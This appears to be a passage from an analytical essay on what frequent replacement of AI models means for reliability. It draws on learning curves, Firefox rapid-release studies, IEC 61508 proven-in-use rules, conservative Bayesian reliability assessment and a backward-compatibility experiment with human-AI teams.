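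Even if organisations learn from their own failures, newcomers may repeat them. SpaceX's small Falcon 1 rocket failed on its first three flights, and some of the causes resembled those of launch failures decades earlier, according to The Space Review's *All things old are new again*. The lessons existed, but SpaceX had to learn some of them again. The Mont Sainte-Odile crash was similar, since earlier crews had run into the same confusing display.

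### Conditions for carry-over in AI

These studies suggest that experience transfers best when it is built into tools and procedures that people keep using, when at least some staff stay in practice, and when the new product resembles the old one. AI developers seem well placed to meet the first condition, because they keep their test suites and training data when a model retires. These work even if the person who created them has left, like the adjusted workstation in the car plant.

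Developers also write down some of their mistakes, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2's reasoning setting, and some publish longer reviews of incidents. But as the Falcon 1 failures showed, a written lesson is useful only if the next team reads it and recognises that it applies. There is little public evidence on how often that happens, or on how long the people who investigate a model's failures stay in their jobs.

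One advantage of short release intervals is that staff have little time to forget the last model. An organisation that forgot at Lockheed's rate would keep 92% of its experience over the two months between typical Opus releases. At the same rate, an aircraft manufacturer that waited ten years before designing its next airliner would keep less than 1%, apart from what it had built into tools, drawings and manuals.

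Some new models are more similar to their predecessors than others. Most experience with o3 should have applied to o3-pro, which ran on the same underlying model. Experience with GPT-6 Astra's predecessor may have been less useful after the switch to a newly trained model, even though both products did similar work for users. The car plant's variants also looked similar in many ways, but defects still rose.

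The learning curve gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose failures in use fall with experience at the car plant's rate ($b$ = 0.3), and a share $\lambda$ of experience counts for the next model. The successor then starts with $\lambda^{-0.3}$ times the old model's final failure rate. Its starting failure rate is 11% higher if $\lambda$ is 70%, as with the L-1011, and twice as high if $\lambda$ is only 10%.

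Losing 90% of the experience means losing much less than 90% of the improvement, because early experience brings the largest gains. The failure rate of a model whose experience had grown from 1 unit to 1,000 would have fallen by 87%. A successor that inherited 100 of those units would start with a rate 75% below the original, keeping about 86% of the improvement. The F-35A's good start is therefore compatible with the Air Force having carried over only a small part of its F-16 experience.

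Repeated replacement does more harm. Let each model add one unit of experience before the next arrives, with 70% counting for the successor. The experience available at launch is 0.7 units for the second model and 1.19 for the third, and it can never exceed

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.3.$$

A single model kept in service for the time that sixty releases take, about ten years at the Opus line's pace, would accumulate 60 units if nobody forgot anything. If the underlying quality were the same, the newest model in the replaced line would fail about 2.6 times as often as the model that stayed in service.

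But developers replace models because they expect the new ones to be better. In this example, the first successor would need to have about 10% fewer failures at the same level of experience to match the old model on the day of the switch. Over sixty releases, an average improvement of 1.6% per release would make up for all the lost experience. If only 10% of experience transferred each time, the average improvement would have to be about 3%, and the first successor would need to be twice as good.

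Nobody has measured $b$ or $\lambda$ for failures of AI models in use, and a new model can also bring faults unrelated to lost experience. The example still shows why replacing a model can do harm in the short run and good in the long run. A particular switch can set a developer back even if its models improve steadily over the years, and users encounter the failures at each switch.

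## Studies of release frequency and software reliability

Software companies argued about how often to replace a product long before AI developers had to decide. In 2011 Mozilla went from releasing about one major version of its Firefox browser a year to one every six weeks. Mozilla defended the change in *Rapidity* (2011), partly by arguing that small, frequent releases improve quality.

When something breaks in a small release, programmers have fewer changes to check. Suppose a company's programmers make 1,000 changes a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a serious fault. A single yearly release has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, of containing at least one such fault. With a release every six weeks, each version contains about 115 changes and the chance is 11%. The expected number of faults over the year is one either way, so releasing more often doesn't prevent faults. But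 a programmer looking for the cause has about 115 recent changes to check instead of 1,000. The difference is larger when two changes that are harmless alone cause a fault together, because 1,000 changes form 499,500 pairs and 115 form only 6,555.

Frequent releases might also prevent some faults by making deadlines matter less. A developer who misses a yearly release has to wait another year, and so may be tempted to include work that isn't ready. According to Squarefree's *Rapid releases and security*, an insider's account, Firefox developers felt less of this pressure after the switch to rapid releases, and security reviewers no longer faced twenty reviews in one month.

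When releases are frequent, testers have less time before each one, and faults have less time to appear in use before the next. Baker (2011), Mozilla's chair, acknowledged in *rapid release process* that some companies found such frequent change potentially unmanageable. Mantyla pointed out in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013) that these companies need time to get their own systems working reliably with each version.

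### Crashes and repairs in Firefox

Mozilla's switch was a natural experiment, meaning that researchers did not control it but it changed one condition much as an experiment would. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared crashes and crash-related bugs in Firefox versions from before and after the switch. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) added the opinions of two Mozilla engineers and an analysis of the code's history.

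| | Traditional versions | Rapid versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between major versions | 52 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug reported after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half for almost every version | Less than half for every version |
| Average number of developers active each month | 145 | 227 |

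Neither the number of bugs reported per day nor the number of crash reports differed significantly between the two groups. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some traditional versions produced fewer than 10,000 crash reports a day and others about 200,000, and a spread that wide could hide a sizeable difference. Khomh and colleagues also did not divide the crash reports by the number of people using each version, so the counts do not measure failure rates.

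The shorter running time before a crash is not clear evidence against rapid releases. One of the engineers said that the drop came around the time of Firefox 4, the last traditional version, and he thought other changes in that version had probably caused it. The measure also includes only sessions that ended in a crash. If programmers eliminate crashes that happen after hours of use, the remaining crashes come sooner on average, even though the browser has improved. After Firefox 4, Mozilla began a project to reduce memory use, which could have had this effect.

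The faster repairs are also hard to interpret. One engineer explained that programmers fixed the easy bugs quickly and left the hard ones for later versions. Repairs may also have seemed faster because the researchers had less time to observe the new versions. Their crash data ended in December 2011, six months after the release of Firefox 5 and almost two years after that of Firefox 3.6. If they checked the bug reports at about the same time, slow repairs to the newer versions would not have happened yet. For example, if programmers have the same chance of fixing a bug each day and fix half of all bugs within 60 days, they will have fixed 37% after 40 days, and the median time for those repairs will be 18 days. Repairs would seem both faster and rarer even if the programmers' work had not changed.

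Reliability also depends on how soon repairs reach users. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) compared 72,114 Firefox issue reports and found that after the switch to rapid releases, developers fixed issues faster but took longer to include the fixes in a release. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) found that traditional releases had prioritised the backlog, while rapid releases favoured issues from the current cycle.

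Mozilla can move much faster in an emergency. Mozilla's *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security* describes how it took less than 21 hours to fix a flaw revealed at a hacking contest. But *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) warns that urgent repairs can introduce new faults.

### Testing on larger and larger groups

Although Firefox released a new version every six weeks, new code took at least 18 weeks to reach the public, because Mozilla worked on several versions at once and moved each one to a larger group of testers every six weeks. Khomh and colleagues give estimates of 100,000 people for the first group, one million for the second and ten million for the third, although one of the engineers put the third group at 1.2 million.

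Even at the lower figure, if 1.2 million people each use the browser for an hour a day, they would accumulate about 50 million hours in six weeks. A fault that occurs once in ten million hours would appear about five times before the public release. Firefox sends Mozilla a report when it crashes, so programmers can learn of such a fault even if no user describes it.

The number of volunteers who worked through scripted tests by hand fell from more than a thousand to thirty after the switch, and those who remained ran a smaller variety of tests on fewer platforms. Large numbers of ordinary users can do some of this work instead, but they are less likely to notice faults that don't cause a crash or to try unusual features.

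Users also moved to new versions more quickly. According to Khomh and colleagues, older versions took seven to nine weeks to fall below half of all crash reports after each release from 3.6 to 5, but only three to five weeks after versions 6 to 8. Both corrections and any new faults therefore reached most people sooner.

### Security flaws in fast and slow versions

In 2012 Mozilla began offering companies a slower-changing version of Firefox. It maintained each release for about a year and changed it almost only to fix security flaws. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared this version with the rapid ones. Each rapid version added an average of 290,000 lines of code, while updates to the slower version added an average of 4,700. About 10% of the code in the rapid versions changed in some way every six weeks.

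The rapid versions of Firefox had 465 known flaws and the slow versions had 420. The difference should have been far larger if new code were the main source of danger. All but 45 of the 465 also affected the slow versions, so about 90% were in older code that both shared. Clark and colleagues concluded that rapid releases had not made Firefox demonstrably more vulnerable.

An average of 22 flaws became public every six weeks in the two years before the switch, and 30 afterwards. The counts vary so much from period to period that a 95% interval for the change runs from about 2 fewer flaws to 20 more, so the data are compatible with no increase or with almost twice as many flaws.

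People had also been examining the older code for years, but had only a few months to find flaws in the last versions in the study. Of the known flaws that originated in rapid versions, 41.5% became public while the version that introduced them was still current. Clark and colleagues stress that this is fewer than half, but it is a large share to become public within six weeks. The true share would be lower if many flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

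### The period before the first known flaw

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found that new software often goes through a quiet period before anyone reports a security flaw. They called this period the honeymoon effect. They examined 700 releases of 38 widely used products, including operating systems, browsers and server programs. In 62% of the releases, the time from release to the first publicly known flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days.

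Security flaw discoveries follow the reverse of a new-type accident hump, with few soon after release and more later. People run into ordinary bugs by using a program, so they report the most common ones soon after release, and earlier studies found that bug reports peak then. People usually find security flaws only by searching for them, and attackers first have to learn how the program works. Once they have found one flaw, the same knowledge and tools help them find others.

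Attackers' choice of targets supports this explanation. In 77% of releases, the first flaw also affected earlier versions, so attackers were mostly finding flaws in code they had already had time to study. The quiet period was also relatively longer when the first flaw was in new code. Clark and colleagues concluded that reusing old code can harm security, although engineers usually consider old code more reliable. Reused car parts had benefited from years of corrections, and no one was studying them for ways to make them fail.

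Some of the effect could come from the way researchers publish flaws. They often give the manufacturer time to prepare a repair before announcing a flaw. This delay lengthens the wait for the first announcement, but it cancels out of the time between the first and the second. If people discover flaws at a constant average rate of $1/m$ and announce each one after a delay $L$, the chance that the first interval is longer than the second is

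$$P = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-L/m}.$$

Without a delay, this is 50%. It reaches the observed 62% when $L$ is about 27% of $m$, for example when people find a flaw every 100 days on average and wait 27 days to announce it. As Clark and colleagues acknowledge, the first announcement may also attract other attackers. These attackers could find a second flaw quickly even if they knew the program no better than before.

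A clean security record soon after release is weak evidence that a program is secure. People found 66 flaws in Windows Vista in its first year and 119 in Windows XP during that same year, and Microsoft credited the difference to its new security procedures. But XP was then about six years old, and people had found only 28 flaws in its own first year.

An AI model that developers replace every two months could be in such a quiet period for its whole time as the main product. This would be an advantage of frequent replacement if attackers had to start again each time, but they often don't. In the 2010 study, about a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the version came out. If a known trick for getting round one model's safeguards also works on the next, the new model has no quiet period.

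### Surveys of software teams

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people who work in software about how often their teams release changes and how often those changes go wrong. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on nearly 5,000 responses. About 23% of respondents said their organisation released software at least once a day, and 24% said less than once a month. When asked what share of changes caused a problem that needed a repair or reversal, 36% put it at 8% or less, and 38% put it above 16%.

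DORA sorted the respondents' teams into seven groups based on answers about speed, stability, burnout and other matters. Two groups, with 40% of respondents in total, released software quickly and had few failures. Another group, with 15%, was slow and stable. DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. The survey shows that teams can have both, but not that a slow team would become more stable by speeding up. Teams with good automated tests may be able to release often because their software is already reliable.

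A team that releases often can have many failures even if only a small share of its releases fail. A team that makes 12 releases a year, 20% of which fail, has 2.4 failures a year, while one that makes 250, 5% of which fail, has 12.5. The second team may still do less harm if its changes are small and it can reverse them within minutes.

The same surveys asked about AI tools that help people write software. In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI use was associated with 7.2% more instability, measured by failed changes and unplanned repairs, and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the speed at which changes reach users. In 2025 heavier AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

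AI tools may produce changes faster than teams can check them. Some argue that this is acceptable because teams can also repair faults faster. DORA looked for signs that heavier AI use weakened the link between instability and outcomes such as burnout and poor product performance, and found none.

These estimates come from comparing people who reported similar circumstances but different use of AI. The comparison can't rule out differences that the survey missed, or show whether AI use or the outcome came first. Teams with unstable software might turn to AI for help with repairs, for example. DORA also designed a new measure of AI use for the 2025 survey, so the change in throughput since 2024 may partly reflect different questions.

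People may also be wrong about their own work. DORA cites a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in which developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Respondents may similarly misremember how many of their team's changes failed in the past six months.

### AI models as releases

The researcher Gene Kim, who worked on the project that became DORA, recalls in the foreword to the 2025 report that reliability seemed to require smaller releases as well as more frequent ones. Firefox's rapid versions were smaller than its yearly ones, but Firefox 5 alone still contained more than 1,000 improvements. Even so, Mozilla's programmers could list every line that had changed. An analysis cited by Clark and colleagues found that changing one Firefox file could directly affect eight others on average, and more than 1,500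 indirectly. Programmers can still trace these connections and choose tests accordingly.

A developer can also compare the weights of two AI models, but billions of differing numbers don't show which answers have changed. Tests can measure how many answers change in a sample of requests, but retraining can affect any answer, so they can't show that the model behaves as before on all other requests. By this standard, a newly trained model is a large release even if its predecessor is only sixty days old.

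An AI developer also usually can't switch off one bad behavior in a retrained model. The developer can bring back the old model, but users then lose all the improvements. Mozilla, by contrast, can switch off an unfinished feature in a new Firefox version and release the others on time.

The updates that developers make between generations vary in how closely they resemble small software releases:

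- Changing a setting is the closest match, because a developer can see exactly what it changed and reverse it at once. Somebody still has to notice the mistake, and it took OpenAI 25 days to restore the reasoning setting that it had lowered by accident in GPT-5.2.
- An edit to a system prompt is just as easy to read and reverse, but its effects are harder to predict. One added sentence can influence the answer to any request.
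- Further training of an existing model, such as OpenAI's update to help GPT-5 Instant recognise users in distress, is the least like a small release, however narrow its purpose.

AI providers may find it easier to copy Firefox's staged testing than its small changes. A provider could send 1% of requests to a new model before moving everyone over, and in a popular service that would be enough to reveal fairly common faults within a day. But wrong answers from an AI model, unlike Firefox crashes, usually aren't reported automatically. The user has to recognise the error and report it, so staged testing will probably catch obvious failures much sooner than convincing mistakes.

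## The mathematics of judging a new version by the old one's record

Staged testing can reveal a new model's common failures quickly, but ruling out rare and serious ones takes much more use, and the next model may be due before that is done. Developers may therefore want to count the old model's record towards the new one. Statisticians who assess safety-critical software have worked out how much confidence in a new version the old one's record can justify.

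### What a failure-free record shows

The usual measure for this kind of software is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen request for its function. Call it $p$. If demands are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a spotless record would still turn up 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

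After 1,000 demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.003, or one in 333. For 99% confidence, the bound after $n$ demands without a failure is about $4.6/n$ instead of $3/n$. A single failure among the $n$ demands raises the 95% bound to about $4.7/n$. An AI model that handled a million requests a day for 60 days without a certain kind of failure could, at the 95% bound, have a true failure probability as high as one in 20 million. If its successor's record starts from zero, the bound goes back to 100%.

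*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the conditions for this calculation. The failure probability has to stay constant, so neither the system nor its operational profile (the mix of tasks and conditions it meets) may change. One demand must not affect the outcome of the next. Somebody also has to notice every failure.

That last condition is probably the hardest for AI models to meet. If users report only one failure in ten, a record with no reports gives a bound of $30/n$ instead of $3/n$. Independence is easier to arrange. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything a program receives between resets as a single input, so a whole conversation with an AI model could count as one demand. This wouldn't work for a model that carries notes between conversations.

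### Identical systems in identical conditions

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor. It sorts these functions into four levels according to how rarely they must fail. The table, based on Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, gives the failure-free use each level requires for functions that run continuously.

| Level | Permitted rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 100 devices running constantly |
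|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 2 | Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 3 | Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| 4 | Below 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 342 years |

Manufacturers would like to count the operating hours they already have by arguing that their software is "proven in use". According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the standard accepts such experience only from an identical system under identical conditions, so hours from a slightly different version don't count.

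The reason is that software doesn't change smoothly. A slightly thinner bracket is slightly weaker, but a program has many points where it does either one thing or another. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating critical software, explains that a small change in the code or the inputs can therefore change a program's behaviour completely. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a program with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If one unusual combination of inputs switches the mode on, and that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, a long record without failures gives no warning.

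Ladkin (2013) invented a longer example in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*. A supplier's temperature sensor has run for half a million hours on version 1.4 of its software without a failure. The supplier then has to use a new supporting chip, and it sells the sensor to a plant that gets extremely hot every day. Earlier plants got that hot only in emergencies, and then shut down. In the heat, the new chips report several errors at once, and the memory for logging them overflows. The sensor fails about every two weeks, while Level 1 would allow one dangerous failure in more than ten years.

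The same story shows a drawback of the strict rule. The supplier releases version 1.5 to correct the fault, and the new version has to build its record from zero. After half a million clean hours, it qualifies for level 1, but a customer who needs level 2 would have to wait years for the rest of the 3 million hours. The customer instead buys from a competitor that logs much less and has qualified its software by following the prescribed development methods.

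The standard's published wording has been looser than the strict rule. Ladkin noted that the 2010 edition's part on software required only "sufficiently similar" use. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013), he reported that a German committee wanted past and future use to have identical statistical properties. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) then issued separate rules for reused software in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), but only for levels 1 and 2. A third edition of the standard extends these rules to the higher levels and adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. According to the IEC, voting on the third edition's software part closed on 13 November 2026.

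Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to object that the strict rule is too "Draconian". A small change can make software much less reliable but rarely does, so the old version's record is still relevant, though somewhat weaker, evidence. Discarding it does the most harm where the requirements are strictest, because nobody can collect enough direct evidence there. It is hard to decide how much less weight to give it.

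### A new system that is probably no worse

Some regulators already accept arguments based on comparison with an older system. A US manufacturer can get simplified approval for a medical device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what such a claim implies when the assessor is not quite sure of it.

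Suppose the assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is $p$, and has confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse. If it is no worse, its failure probability is at most $p$. If it is worse, nothing the assessor has said rules out that it fails every time. The worst-case expected failure probability is therefore

$$c \times p + (1-c) \times 1 = 1 - (1-p)c.$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $c = 0.99$, this is about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times the old system's failure probability. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the old system were ten times as reliable, the result would fall only to 0.01001, whereas raising $c$ to 0.999 would lower it to 0.0011.

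This is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In the conservative method, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation finds the most pessimistic result among all the priors that fit those beliefs.

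That answer can be far too pessimistic, since nobody expects a replacement to fail on every demand. An assessor who could also show that a worse version would fail at most once in 1,000 demands would get $0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.000109$. Limiting how often a worse version can fail therefore helps as much as making a worse version less likely.

Testing does this quickly. The table applies Littlewood and colleagues' formula to the same example, with $p = 0.0001$ and $c = 0.99$.

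| Tests the new system has passed | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 |

After $n$ successes, the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about once in $n$ demands, because a much worse one would probably have failed already and a much better one would do little harm. If the assessor ignored the old system and started by treating every failure probability as equally likely, the expected failure probability after 1,000 successes would be about 0.001. In this example, including the old system's record lowers that figure almost tenfold.

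However, no number of tests can bring the worst case below 0.0001, because a system that is "no worse" than the old one may be only as good, and such a system could pass any finite number of tests. The limit falls if the assessor has reason to think that the old system was better than anyone could prove. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues assume 99% confidence that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 99% confidence that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 successful tests, the worst case is still 0.001. If the assessor also assigns a 50% chance to the old system having had no faults at all, the worst case drops to 0.000029. That belief might be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but hardly for a large neural network.

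The old system's failure probability is never known exactly either. By the $3/n$ rule, 30,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0001. Treating that confidence as a probability leaves a 5% doubt about the old system, which adds to the 1% doubt about the replacement. The worst-case expected value of the replacement's failure probability is then about 0.06 before any testing.

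### Why the old record is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues showed that it is optimistic to use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one and update it with the new system's tests, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The method looks cautious because it gives no credit for improvement.

Suppose, for example, that the old system fails either once in 100 demands or once in 100,000, and the assessor considers both equally likely. The new system then passes 1,000 tests. A system that fails once in 100 demands has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all, so the assessor who took the shortcut practically rules out that failure rate. The expected failure probability falls to about 0.00001.

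Now suppose the new system is better than the old one, but only in the bad case. If the old system failed once in 100 demands, the new one fails once in 1,000, and otherwise the two are equally good. Turning an obviously bad system into a moderately bad one makes the remaining danger harder to detect. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the assessor can't rule it out. The expected failure probability is about 0.00028, or 27 times as high as the shortcut suggests, even though the new system is never worse than the old one.

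The effect also appears with more realistic priors. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system has an expected failure probability of 0.001. After 10,000 successful tests of the new system, the shortcut gives 0.00008 and the worst case is 0.00014. After 100,000 tests, the worst case is about three times the shortcut's figure.

### When claims of improvement reduce testing

Everything so far depends on $c$, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that could support a value. The strongest comes from adding a safety monitor that can only prevent failures, because the new system then fails only where the old one would have failed too. Correcting known faults is weaker evidence, since a correction sometimes introduces another fault. Better development methods are weaker still, because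 they make good systems more likely in general but provide little evidence about one particular system.

A filter added to an AI model resembles the monitor, at least for the harmful answers it is meant to stop, but it can also block good answers, so the claim would not cover every kind of failure. Retraining is closer to the other two kinds of evidence, because a developer may have good reasons to expect a better model but cannot show that it fails only where the old one did.

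Salako and colleagues calculated how much testing such a claim saves. In one case, a system must fail less than once in 100 million runs. The assessor is 90% confident that each version meets a design target a hundred times stricter, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. The table, calculated from their formula, shows how many failure-free runs the new version needs for 95% confidence that it meets the requirement.

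| Failure-free runs of the old version | Runs the new version needs |
|---|---|
| Old version left out of the calculation | 75 million |
| Hardly any | 81 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The 90% confidence in the design target reduces the number of runs required to 75 million, from the 300 million that the $3/n$ rule would require without it. The old version's record can cut the 75 million to less than a quarter of that, but once the record exceeds 460 million runs, a longer record increases the number required.

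This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out that the old version is nearly perfect while the new one just misses the requirement. The longer the old version runs without failing, the more likely it is to be nearly perfect, and the more weight this possibility gets. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable. They suggest that an assessor who gets this result should look for evidence left out of the calculation, for example about how the two versions' reliabilities are related.

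A weak claim of improvement doesn't help. If the assessor were 80% confident that the new version was no worse, the new version would need at least 87 million runs however long the old one's record was, so the assessor would do better to ignore that record.

Even a clean record across several earlier products may leave substantial doubt about a new one. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, considered three similar products that had each handled 10 million demands without failing. Under most of the starting beliefs they tried, a fourth product had about a 75% chance of doing the same. If the fourth product had already handled 10 million demands without failing, its chance of handling another 10 million was above 90%. That second figure depends on starting beliefs that gave serious weight to the product being nearly perfect. If every failure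 probability had been equally likely at the start, the figure would have been only about 50%.

The 75% figure is low because three products are only three examples of what the developer can build, however long each ran. Littlewood and Wright conjectured that with $k - 1$ flawless predecessors, the chance for the next product approaches $(k-1)/k$ as the records get longer. A developer would then need 19 flawless predecessors to reach 95%. AI developers release new models often enough that they could collect that many within a few years, but only if the models are similar enough to count as one family and none has the failure in question.

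### Accidents over repeated replacements

The calculations above concern a single replacement. A simple model can illustrate what happens when replacements keep coming, though its numbers are not a forecast for AI. Suppose that a type's total number of accidents grows with its hours of use $H$ as

$$N(H) = kH^{0.69},$$

where $k$ is a constant and the exponent comes from the curve fitted to the F-16's record. Because the exponent is below 1, each further hour adds fewer accidents than the one before.

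Compare one type that stays in service for $10T$ hours with ten types that serve for $T$ hours each. If nothing carries over, each of the ten starts at the top of the curve, and the ratio of accidents is

$$\frac{10 \times kT^{0.69}}{k(10T)^{0.69}} = 10^{0.31} \approx 2.04.$$

The replaced types have about twice as many accidents for the same amount of use.

Now let half of the accumulated experience carry over each time. Measure experience in units of $T$ hours. The first type starts with none and ends with 1 unit, so the second starts with 0.5. It ends with 1.5, so the third starts with 0.75, and later types start with amounts ever closer to 1. A type that starts with experience $E$ has

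$$kT^{0.69}\left[(E+1)^{0.69} - E^{0.69}\right]$$

accidents. The bracket is 1 for the first type, 0.70 for the second and 0.65 for the third, and it settles near 0.61. The ten brackets add up to 6.68. The long-lived type's total on the same scale is $10^{0.69} = 4.90$, so the ratio is about 1.36. Carrying over half of the experience removes about two thirds of the extra accidents.

So far the types differ only in experience. If each new design is also better, it has a lower $k$. Let each type have $g$ times as many accidents as its predecessor after the same number of hours. With no carry-over, the replaced types break even with the long-lived one when

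$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^9 = 10^{0.69} \approx 4.90,$$

which gives $g \approx 0.83$. Each type has to start about 17% safer than the last. The table shows how both results change with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Accidents relative to one long-lived type | Improvement needed at each replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten types, no carry-over | 2.04 | 17% |
| Ten types, half carries over | 1.36 | 8% |
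| Ten types, 90% carries over | 1.06 | 2% |
| Ten types, no carry-over, each used twice as much as the last | 1.62 | 6% |
| Ten types, no carry-over, exponent 0.5 | 3.16 | 31% |
| Ten types, no carry-over, exponent 0.9 | 1.26 | 5% |
| Sixty types, no carry-over | 3.56 | 6% |
| Sixty types, half carries over | 2.21 | 3% |

The exponent strongly affects how much is lost by replacing a type. A lower exponent means that a type improves faster with use, so there is more to lose by replacing it. With an exponent of 1, types would not improve with use, and nothing would be lost by replacing them.

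Replacement raises the overall accident rate less when use is growing, which matters for AI because the number of users has been rising. If each type gets twice as much use as the last, about half of all use goes to the final type, whose accident rate has time to drop substantially.

A series of sixty types, about ten years of releases at the Opus line's recent pace, requires a smaller improvement at each step than a series of ten, but a larger total improvement. With no carry-over, the last of ten types has to be 82% safer than the first at the same number of hours, and the last of sixty has to be 97% safer.

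Aviation has achieved improvements of this size, but slowly. The F-35A's early losses were 96% below those of the F-16, which came more than thirty years earlier. Whether an AI developer can improve by 6% every two months depends on which failures one counts.

The model also makes learning depend only on hours of use. But corrections take human work, and heavier use does little to speed up that work. The model may therefore understate the harm from frequent replacement, unless the corrections are carried over to later types.

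Small doubts about each replacement also add up. Suppose a line of sixty models involves 59 replacements, and at each one the developer is right to be 99% confident that the new model is no worse than the old one. If the replacements are independent, the chance that at least one new model is worse than the one it replaced is $1 - 0.99^{59}$, or about 45%.

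## Experiments and surveys on users whose automation changes

A new model can fail less often than the old one and still leave some users worse off, if it makes mistakes in cases where they had learned not to check.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on the elderly. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions that she would not have made with the old version.

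### An experiment with an AI assistant called Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with an online game. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether each of 150 boxes was defective. For each box, an AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

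The correct answers were random, so nobody could get better at judging boxes. But Marvin's mistakes followed a rule. For example, he might be wrong about every blue, square box. Because he was right 80% of the time, a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average ($0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$). Workers could make money only by learning when to trust him.

Halfway through the game, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the rule for its mistakes stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which made no new mistakes; for example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which was wrong about some boxes that the old version had judged correctly.

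Workers with the compatible update did better than they would have without an update. Those with the incompatible update did worse, although their assistant had become more accurate. Performance dipped after the update and then levelled off again as workers learned the new rule.

The payments made an incompatible update likely to harm workers. A worker who knew the old rule perfectly would earn an average of \$2.40 on the last 75 boxes without an update, and at most about \$2.55 with one. Accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents, more than the update could add. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate decisions with serious consequences. A user has less to lose from an update when mistakes have less serious consequences.

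### An update that fixes ten errors and adds three

Suppose the payments are the same, the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user knows which 20 to check. An update then fixes 10 of the old errors but adds 3 in cases the user has learned to trust.

| | Old model | New model, old habits | New model, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the model gets right | 80 | 87 | 87 |
| Right answers the user accepts | 80 | 77 | 87 |
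| Wrong answers the user accepts | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cases the user checks | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Earnings | \$3.20 | \$2.60 | \$3.48 |

The user's earnings fall by 19% at first. The ten corrections bring no benefit yet because the user is still checking those cases, and the user accepts the three new errors. A user who had never learned when to check and accepted everything would go from earning nothing to earning \$1.40. The same update can therefore hurt careful, experienced users and help careless ones.

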